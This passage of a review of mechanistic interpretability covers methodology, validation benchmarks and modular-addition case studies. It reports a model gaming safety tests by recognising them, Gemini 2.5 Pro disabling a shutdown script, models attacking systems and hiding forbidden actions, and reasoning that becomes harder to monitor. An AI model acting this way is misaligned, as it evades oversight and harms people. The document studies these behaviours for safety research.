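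One reply is that scientists routinely look for mechanisms in complex systems. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also groups networks with the weather and the brain, but notes that neuroscientists study the brain's mechanisms at several levels. Monod and Jacob worked out how *E. coli* controls a few genes without understanding most of the rest of the cell. Their success supports looking for the mechanisms of particular behaviours, but gives much less support to the hope of explaining everything a network does, since biologists have not fully explained even *E. coli*. The complexity argument is therefore strongest against full reverse engineering. Its force against more modest work depends on whether the behaviours people worry about have mechanisms small enough to find.

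Another reply is that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to mention every weight. *Mechanistic?* describes a theory of *causal abstraction*, on which a simple causal model can faithfully represent a more detailed one. Roughly, changing a quantity in the simple model should have the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. This leaves open how simple the model should be, which was Franklin-Hall's question about the nerve cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like some mechanists before them, answer that it depends on the purpose, since steering a model approximately requires less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe.

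Some researchers would rather look for general laws of how networks learn, and a proposal for a physics-like theory of this kind appeared in 2026. Such laws could be very useful without describing any circuits, much as thermodynamics made rapid progress without a theory of atoms. But a law that holds for networks in general would probably not explain why one particular network attacked someone's computer, which is the sort of thing safety researchers need to know. Thermodynamics is also a mildly encouraging precedent for researchers who look for parts, because atoms were later shown to exist.

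*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by Iwan Williams and colleagues, makes a friendlier criticism. It argues that progress often depends on using concepts such as explanation, representation and agency carefully, and that philosophers can help to expose hidden assumptions, though they have no ready-made answers. In *Zoom In*, for example, Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". This matters in practice because a neuron that detects fur will respond to a fur coat as well as to a dog. An experimenter can easily test for this with pictures of coats, but only after someone has noticed the two possibilities.

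### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were disappointed by progress towards this aim, both in their own work and in other people's. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already moved away from that aim by the time of a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin in July. According to the episode's introduction, picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, as long as people also use other techniques.

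The team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of a long list. The team judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activations with few features. The error shrank, but nobody knew what a given amount of remaining error meant. Practical tests were more informative. Nanda and colleagues had expected classifiers built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. However, the features were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model that it recognises a name and can recall facts about it.

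They also mention that self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret, and that the most important behaviours now involve large models acting over many steps, which existing techniques handle poorly. The team therefore decided to judge its work by *proxy tasks*, objective tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected in later ones.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. By comparing one pair of prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse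 autoencoders did not do better.

We should treat the 8 per cent figure with some caution, because steering may be another fat-handed intervention. Subtracting the direction could make the model misbehave by disrupting something else, as well as by hiding from the model that it was in a test. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. Adding random directions of the same strength would be one useful comparison.

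Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. While solving maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team kept much of what it learned from the earlier work. It still uses steering and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, and still tries to falsify its hypotheses by intervening. It gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but still considers them powerful tools for open-ended discovery. Nanda and colleagues also say that full reverse engineering is one bet among several, and that others need not give it up.

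In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a very precise MRI scan that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has since shifted away from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

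Lindsey's reasons have a lot to do with how models have changed. People often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which is a natural question for interpretability.

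The new work includes monitoring activations for misaligned intentions that a model does not express, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text. But the team still does a good deal of basic science, including research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

The two laboratories reached similar decisions for partly opposite reasons. Nanda and colleagues recommend reading a model's written reasoning early on because this takes little effort and often works, whereas Lindsey wants better ways to examine a model's internals because reading its written reasoning may stop working. If Lindsey is right, the Gemini investigation will be a poor guide to investigating later models.

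### Whether usefulness is the right test

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries rarely come from asking in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right. The question would then be how many researchers should do each kind of work, and examples of famous scientists don't help much in deciding that.

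*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific objection. Methods that look inside a model take extra effort and have to compete with easier methods that treat the model as a black box. If researchers keep only the methods that perform best on the task, they will select for performance, whether or not those methods reveal anything about the model. The essay also warns that a system that translates activations into text can describe thoughts the model never had.

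Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues also recognise that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector could do well on a test by catching only models that explicitly write that they should lie, and miss more careful deception. Suppressing extra heartbeats was also a proxy, and doctors discovered their mistake only by counting deaths. Researchers who worry about future AI systems can't yet measure the outcome they care about, so they have more reason than the doctors did to want some idea of why a method works.

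The Sonnet example also doesn't fully fit the advice of Nanda and colleagues. By their own account, the research began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues allow for curiosity, but they recommend limiting it to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task to validate the findings.

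Some researchers have become more hopeful about the original programme. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the early evidence as showing that neurons were hopelessly tangled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. If these results hold up, neurons may be reasonable parts after all, and the harder problem will be explaining how billions of weights make them work together.

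## Testing the methods on a microprocessor whose design is known

When researchers claim to have found a mechanism in a trained network, there is no known correct answer to check the claim against. One way to test their methods is to try them on a system that people already understand. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, did this as a thought experiment. Two neuroscientists later did it with a computer chip, and AI researchers now do it with networks whose circuits they chose themselves.

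### The broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, worried that biologists understood such processes less as they published more about them. In an essay, he imagined biologists trying to repair an old radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it should play music. They buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal object, evidently the aerial, which the researchers name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory then shows that some radios play without it but need a graphite object, which it names the Really Important Component. The laboratories argue until someone finds the switch that selects which of the two a radio uses.

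Eventually the biologists have a list of every part, its connections and what happens when it is removed. With this list they can replace a part that has visibly burnt out. But if several parts are badly tuned, the biologists can't tell from how the parts look or connect. An engineer would use a circuit diagram, which gives each part's electrical value in standard notation, so that anyone trained can recognise an amplifier and calculate what it should do. Lazebnik says the diagram for this radio was lost, which partly explains why it is still broken.

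This criticism is a little unfair to genetics, because Jacob and Monod worked out the lac switch largely by breaking its parts in combinations that let them distinguish between rival explanations. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replies that biologists can edit a genome much as programmers edit code, without a deep understanding of the whole organism. That works if they already know which edit will have the effect they want.

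### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something like Lazebnik's experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the chip through a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Their work produced a complete wiring diagram and a simulation accurate enough to start up the Atari games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours of an animal and studied the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

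The researchers knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The circuit that does the addition consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

First they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

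| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

None of the 186 transistors can have been designed specifically for Donkey Kong. The 6502 came out in 1975, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, and the game came out in 1981.

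Damaging one transistor could stop only one game from starting, even if that transistor has no special role in the game. Suppose the damage stops the chip from carrying a 1 out of the last binary digit. The chip still adds 5 and 2 correctly, because 101 + 010 = 111 needs no carrying. But it gets 5 + 3 wrong, because 101 + 011 now comes to 110, or 6. If only Donkey Kong adds 5 and 3 before its first frame, only Donkey Kong will crash. Another game might need the same transistor to carry a digit a moment later, but Jonas and Kording wouldn't have seen that failure because they checked only whether the games started.

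The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful:

- **Correlating activity with behaviour.** Some transistors switched on much more often at particular levels of brightness on the screen. None of the five that Jonas and Kording display has any direct role in setting the brightness. They suspect that the correlation reflects different stages of the game.
- **Mapping connections.** An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their wiring. One type did contain transistors that store information, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal what the region computes.
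- **Recording whole regions.** Average activity showed rhythms much like those in brains, which were by-products of the computation. Testing whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's found some real influences but missed the obvious effect of the accumulator, which holds results, on other stores of numbers.
- **Summarising all the transistors at once.** Six patterns captured much of the activity. Some of them matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip processes information.

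The simulation required the wiring diagram, but even with the diagram and all the other data, these methods could not produce an explanation of the microprocessor.

### Brains are different, and so were the experiments

When Jonas presented the work in 2015, some neuroscientists were delighted and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they don't always respond the same way to the same situation. Sejnowski also said that in a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program.

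Spare circuits and variable responses should make a brain harder to study than a chip, so these differences are a poor defence of the methods. The point about software is a better defence, because part of a brain could specialise in one behaviour. Jonas and Kording agree that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the 6502. A trained network is more like the brain in this respect, because training adjusts its weights to its tasks. One of its neurons could be devoted to one subject, but finding that one task fails without the neuron is not enough to show that it is.

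In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster thinks other experiments would have succeeded. An experimenter could vary the voltages on a single transistor to learn that it is a switch, then do the same with a handful of transistors to identify the logic gates. The experimenter could then find an adder by setting the inputs of a slightly larger circuit and reading its output, and use the wiring diagram to see how these modules fit together. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

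This seems right, and it is roughly how Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. But Benster's procedure requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins. The 6502's designers could identify those boundaries, while Benster admits that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules.

### Networks with an answer key

AI researchers can also test their methods on networks whose design is known. A *transformer* is the type of network behind most language models, and a tool called Tracr (2023) converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know where in the network each step happens. InterpBench, a later collection, contains more realistic transformers, trained to carry out a known computation in known places. But such collections test only whether a method can *locate* a circuit, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in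 Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out, and Lazebnik's biologists could also locate parts. The paper introduces a benchmark, built on InterpBench, for explaining what the parts do.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined the two kinds of test. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses four ordinary language models and one trained to contain a known circuit. In one task, the model has to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", where the answer is Anna. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance, and the top of the ranking is its proposed circuit. The benchmark then replaces the signals on all the other connections with those from a different input and measures how much of the behaviour is left:

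faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer, and "empty" means that every connection has been replaced. If the full model scores 5, the empty model scores 1 and the circuit scores 4, faithfulness is 3/4. This measure is narrower than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness because it concerns only outputs.

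In ordinary models, MIB measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. With the known circuit, it can check the ranking directly. The score is then the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list these results for the name task:

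| Method | Distance from GPT-2 Small's behaviour (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, using average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, using another input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| A refined version, using another input | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each connection from the slope of the output, which is much faster than actually patching every connection. The methods are clearly better than chance, but a score of 0.81 still leaves many false alarms when most connections lie outside the circuit. The second method reproduced GPT-2's behaviour much less well than the third, yet was slightly better at finding the true circuit. This is weak evidence because the two columns come from different networks, but a method that reproduces behaviour well may not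 be as good at finding the mechanism. In the shared task, new methods reduced the best distance for GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02, partly by combining existing rankings.

MIB also tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular quantity. The best method was *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a direction along which swapping activations between inputs changes the answer in the way a hypothesis predicts. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons.

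Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They compared pairs of equally large circuits and defined the better one as the circuit that more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in ordinary language models, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

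Some of this is expected because their faithfulness score compares the probabilities of all possible answers, while the test on new prompts counts only the top answer. But how the researchers removed the rest of the network also mattered. They tested this on a task about comparing years, using circuits they had made by editing a published one. Choosing between circuits by faithfulness gave the wrong choice in 4.4 per cent of pairs when they replaced the other signals with ones from another prompt, and in 53.4 per cent when they used zeros. The remaining parts were receiving inputs they would not normally get. In 100 selected cases where the wrong choice persisted, restoring some of the normal signals reversed the choice in 96.

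These results don't settle how to test an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still finds no widely accepted standards for doing so, and leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth. Networks with planted circuits provide a known ground truth, but they can't show how well a method will do on a circuit nobody planted.

### When later parts make up for a missing one

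Unlike the 6502 with a disabled transistor, language models often compensate for ablations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, which carries information between words, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so might encourage backup mechanisms.

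Part of the explanation is that language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard overall size. Suppose two parts contribute 3 and 4 at right angles, so the total has length 5. Rescaling it to length 1 turns the contributions into 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher ablates the second part, the first becomes 1, although the part itself hasn't changed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling made up for about 30 per cent of the direct effect of an *attention head*, one of the units in an attention layer. The figure is rough, because compensation varied a lot and they had to cap extreme values.

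Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the other parts are responding to damage. They changed a signal gradually instead of deleting it, while four language models judged statements true or false. Let λ be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later part to the right answer was then close to a straight line:

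contribution = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. In normal use the part contributes −1, which works against the right answer. It contributes nothing when half the signal is removed, and +1 when all of it is removed. The part follows the same rule throughout, even though the final change looks like a repair. The neuron c in the earlier made-up example of self-repair, where c = max(0, 12 − 6a), is also a counterweight of this kind. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the damage and then switch on.

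Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, as in the example, and positive in the other 16, which reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at the halfway points fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, though Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent is a different quantity.

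They chose parts connected with words for truth and falsity, and certified the straight line only within the normal range of the signal. Counterweights may therefore be less common elsewhere. If the finding generalises, compensation will be easier to deal with, because researchers could find the counterweights by making small changes to a working model, without first guessing where a backup might be.

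### When the patched activation is unnatural

Patching can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. This can happen in the earlier two-neuron network, where a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂), if we add a later neuron, d = max(0, a − b), and make the output 6a + 0.5b + 10d. Brightness is never negative, so a is never larger than b, and d is zero for every input. When both dots have a brightness of 1, a is 0, b is 2 and the output is 1. Copying in a = 5 from a run with brightnesses of 6 and 1 makes d equal to 3 and raises the output to 61. Half of that increase comes from d, which is zero on every normal run.

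In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues showed that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the natural range. Some experiments multiply a feature by up to 15. Such activations can be harmless, if the difference doesn't affect later parts of the network, or they can trigger a hidden pathway like d.

To measure the danger, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. One task was to continue sentences about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". When distributed alignment search learned its direction in a model with the more easily detected kinds of pathway, the planted pathways produced most of the effect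 in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. This happened because the search looks for whatever changes the answer, and the pathways had a strong effect on it. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share to under 5 per cent.

Ordinary models may contain few such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. These figures could also miss some cases, because the check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

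Researchers often check that patched activations resemble natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions stayed within the natural range, and that equally large changes at the next position in the text had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that the effect didn't come from general disruption, but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, because on the pronoun task in Liu and Chen's experiments, the interventions that succeeded through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful interventions.

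## Small networks that learned arithmetic: one behaviour, several explanations

Researchers who build a circuit into a network know what the correct explanation is, but the network did not learn that circuit. They can instead train a very small network on a simple mathematical task and work out what it learned. Such networks serve as model organisms, much as *E. coli* did for Jacob and Monod. They take little compute to train and are small enough to examine completely.

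Researchers often use *modular addition*, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the *modulus*. Clocks use a modulus of 12. Seven plus eight is 15, which leaves a remainder of 3, so eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. With a modulus of 113 there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check the network's answer to every one. Networks trained on this task also show a puzzling effect called *grokking*, in which they first memorise the training examples and only much later, suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly.

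### Adding angles

One way to do the sum is to add angles on a clock face. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, or 3 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that a one-layer transformer trained with a modulus of 113 had learned a version of this method. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, where 2π is a full turn and k, the *frequency*, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before returning to the start. The network then adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, using identities from school trigonometry:

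cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 7 and 8 on the clock face, these come to 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer, but some wrong answers come very close. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

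### The evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. The weights that represent the input numbers made substantial use of only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network relied on five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a formula with a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies.

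They then used ablation to test whether the waves mattered. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output scores considerably raised the *loss*, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Blocking the ten patterns and leaving everything else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values their formulas predicted, and the network's accuracy did not change.

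The explanation also helped to explain grokking. By tracking how much the network relied on the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that it had memorised its examples after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually came to rely on the waves, while its performance on new questions hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly when training, which penalised large weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers. The change behind the improvement had been under way for most of the training. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it led to a finding about how the network learned, not only about the finished network. However, it did not let them predict *when* a network would improve.

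They wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. But a network could use waves at a few frequencies without combining them by these identities, and much of the evidence would look the same.

### A second method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, as the clock method requires. In another, they fixed the attention to always pass on both inputs equally. This network also learned the task, apparently by a different method.

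The *pizza* method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face with a radius of 1, the averages are:

| Inputs | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 225° | 0.97 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 45° | 0.97 | 3 |
| 5 and 10 | 225° | 0.26 | 3 |
| 1 and 7 | None | 0 | 8 |
| 2 and 8 | None | 0 | 10 |

Pairs with the same answer have averages on the same line through the centre. Doubling either direction on that line, 45° or 225°, gives 90°, or 3 o'clock. A network can double an angle without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two neurons that replace negative totals with zero can together produce an absolute value. The resulting score is

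|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. When the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 7 are, their average is at the centre and the method cannot find the answer. With 59 evenly spaced points, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network handles these pairs by using several circles with different frequencies, since inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

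Zhong and colleagues looked for measurements that should differ between the two methods. In the pizza method, the inputs matter only through their average, so a small change to either should have the same effect, whereas in the clock method the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The correct answer's score should also depend on the distance between the inputs, but only in the pizza method.

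| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of nudging each input (1 means identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| How little the right answer's score depends on the distance between inputs (from 0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also compared the formulas on the network with fixed attention, keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. If they had tested only the clock formula, 75 per cent might have looked like a good fit. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the clock formula accounted for 95 per cent, which favours the clock there, but their formula had five frequencies, so the two fits are not directly comparable.

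Zhong and colleagues could shift a network from one method to the other by adjusting how much of the ordinary attention it kept. Some networks may use both methods at once. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others also answered correctly, with arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves that the team did not fully analyse.

### One method or two?

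These results were hard to reconcile with the universality hypothesis, which says that similar networks should learn similar circuits. Two papers defended the hypothesis in 2025.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of roughly suitable numbers, and several frequencies together single it out.

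On this account, the number of frequencies should grow slowly with the modulus. Their theorem implies that with a modulus of 113, six frequencies picked at random have at least a 90 per cent chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. With a modulus ten times larger, eight are enough. The networks they trained on many different moduli followed this pattern. When they replaced the neurons in trained networks of one to four layers with simple waves, accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent.

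In the first layer, a neuron's total input was close to the sum of two waves, one varying with a and the other with b. This suggests that the multiplication happens mainly when the neuron sets negative totals to zero, rather than in attention, where it happens in the clock account.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. A clock should arrange the pairs of inputs around the edge of a circle, but in both networks the pairs filled a disc, as averaging would produce. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that the two designs differed only slightly in which inputs activated the neurons most.

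This finding and the earlier measurements could both be right, because most of those measurements concerned the networks' final scores and the disc appears at an earlier stage. But if both networks start by averaging, it is hard to argue that they use completely different methods.

Later papers have done more to extend this work than to settle the question. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies a network ends up with depend on its random starting weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in a network that does the sums with pictures of numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained to multiply turns the problem into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so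 adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Earlier researchers had looked for the kind of waves that suit addition, and so had thought the method for multiplication was less interpretable.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* still calls modular addition "fully reverse-engineered", citing Nanda's and Zhong's papers. That seems too strong, because McCracken and colleagues list basic questions that remain open, such as how many neurons each frequency needs. Researchers broadly agree that many of these networks use waves at a few frequencies. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one method or two depends partly on how finely one describes them. Franklin-Hall raised the same problem about the nerve cell.

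### Whether the evidence picks out one explanation

The clock and pizza explanations predict different measurements, but a more serious possibility is that several explanations pass every test researchers normally use. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can determine it uniquely. Knowing that two numbers add up to 10 does not identify either of them. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard.

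Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for a computer to list the possible circuits. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

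They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own, with an average of about 536 acceptable readings of each, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where swapping activations had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has four neurons:

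h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₄ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The network adds h₁ − 2h₂ to h₃ + h₄ and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons gives the right answers without the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a component *sufficient* for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs with only that component active, and *necessary* if the behaviour disappears without it. Here each pair is sufficient but neither is necessary. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency could report either pair as the mechanism, although the network is best described as computing the answer twice, once in each pair.

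Single neurons can be ambiguous too. The value of h₁ is the number of inputs that are 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as "at least one input is 1" if both 1 and 2 count as "on", or as "both inputs are 1" if only 2 does. Méloux and colleagues rejected readings that did not fit the rest of the circuit, but a great many remained.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as layer size grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a place in the network, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four tasks.

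The totals exaggerate how different the explanations are, because they count the same algorithm in two overlapping places as two incompatible explanations. It is also unclear how much the results tell us about language models, which use their neurons for much more than computing XOR. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to go away in larger models should show why. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

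### Matching a network to an algorithm

When Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, they used tests from causal abstraction, the theory that matching changes to a simple model and a network should have matching effects.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the answer is 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, S is 9. If 9 replaces 3 as the value of S in the first sum, the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. To test the proposal, a researcher runs the network on both sets of numbers, copies whatever represents S from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network outputs 12. The proportion of such swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the algorithm matches the network.

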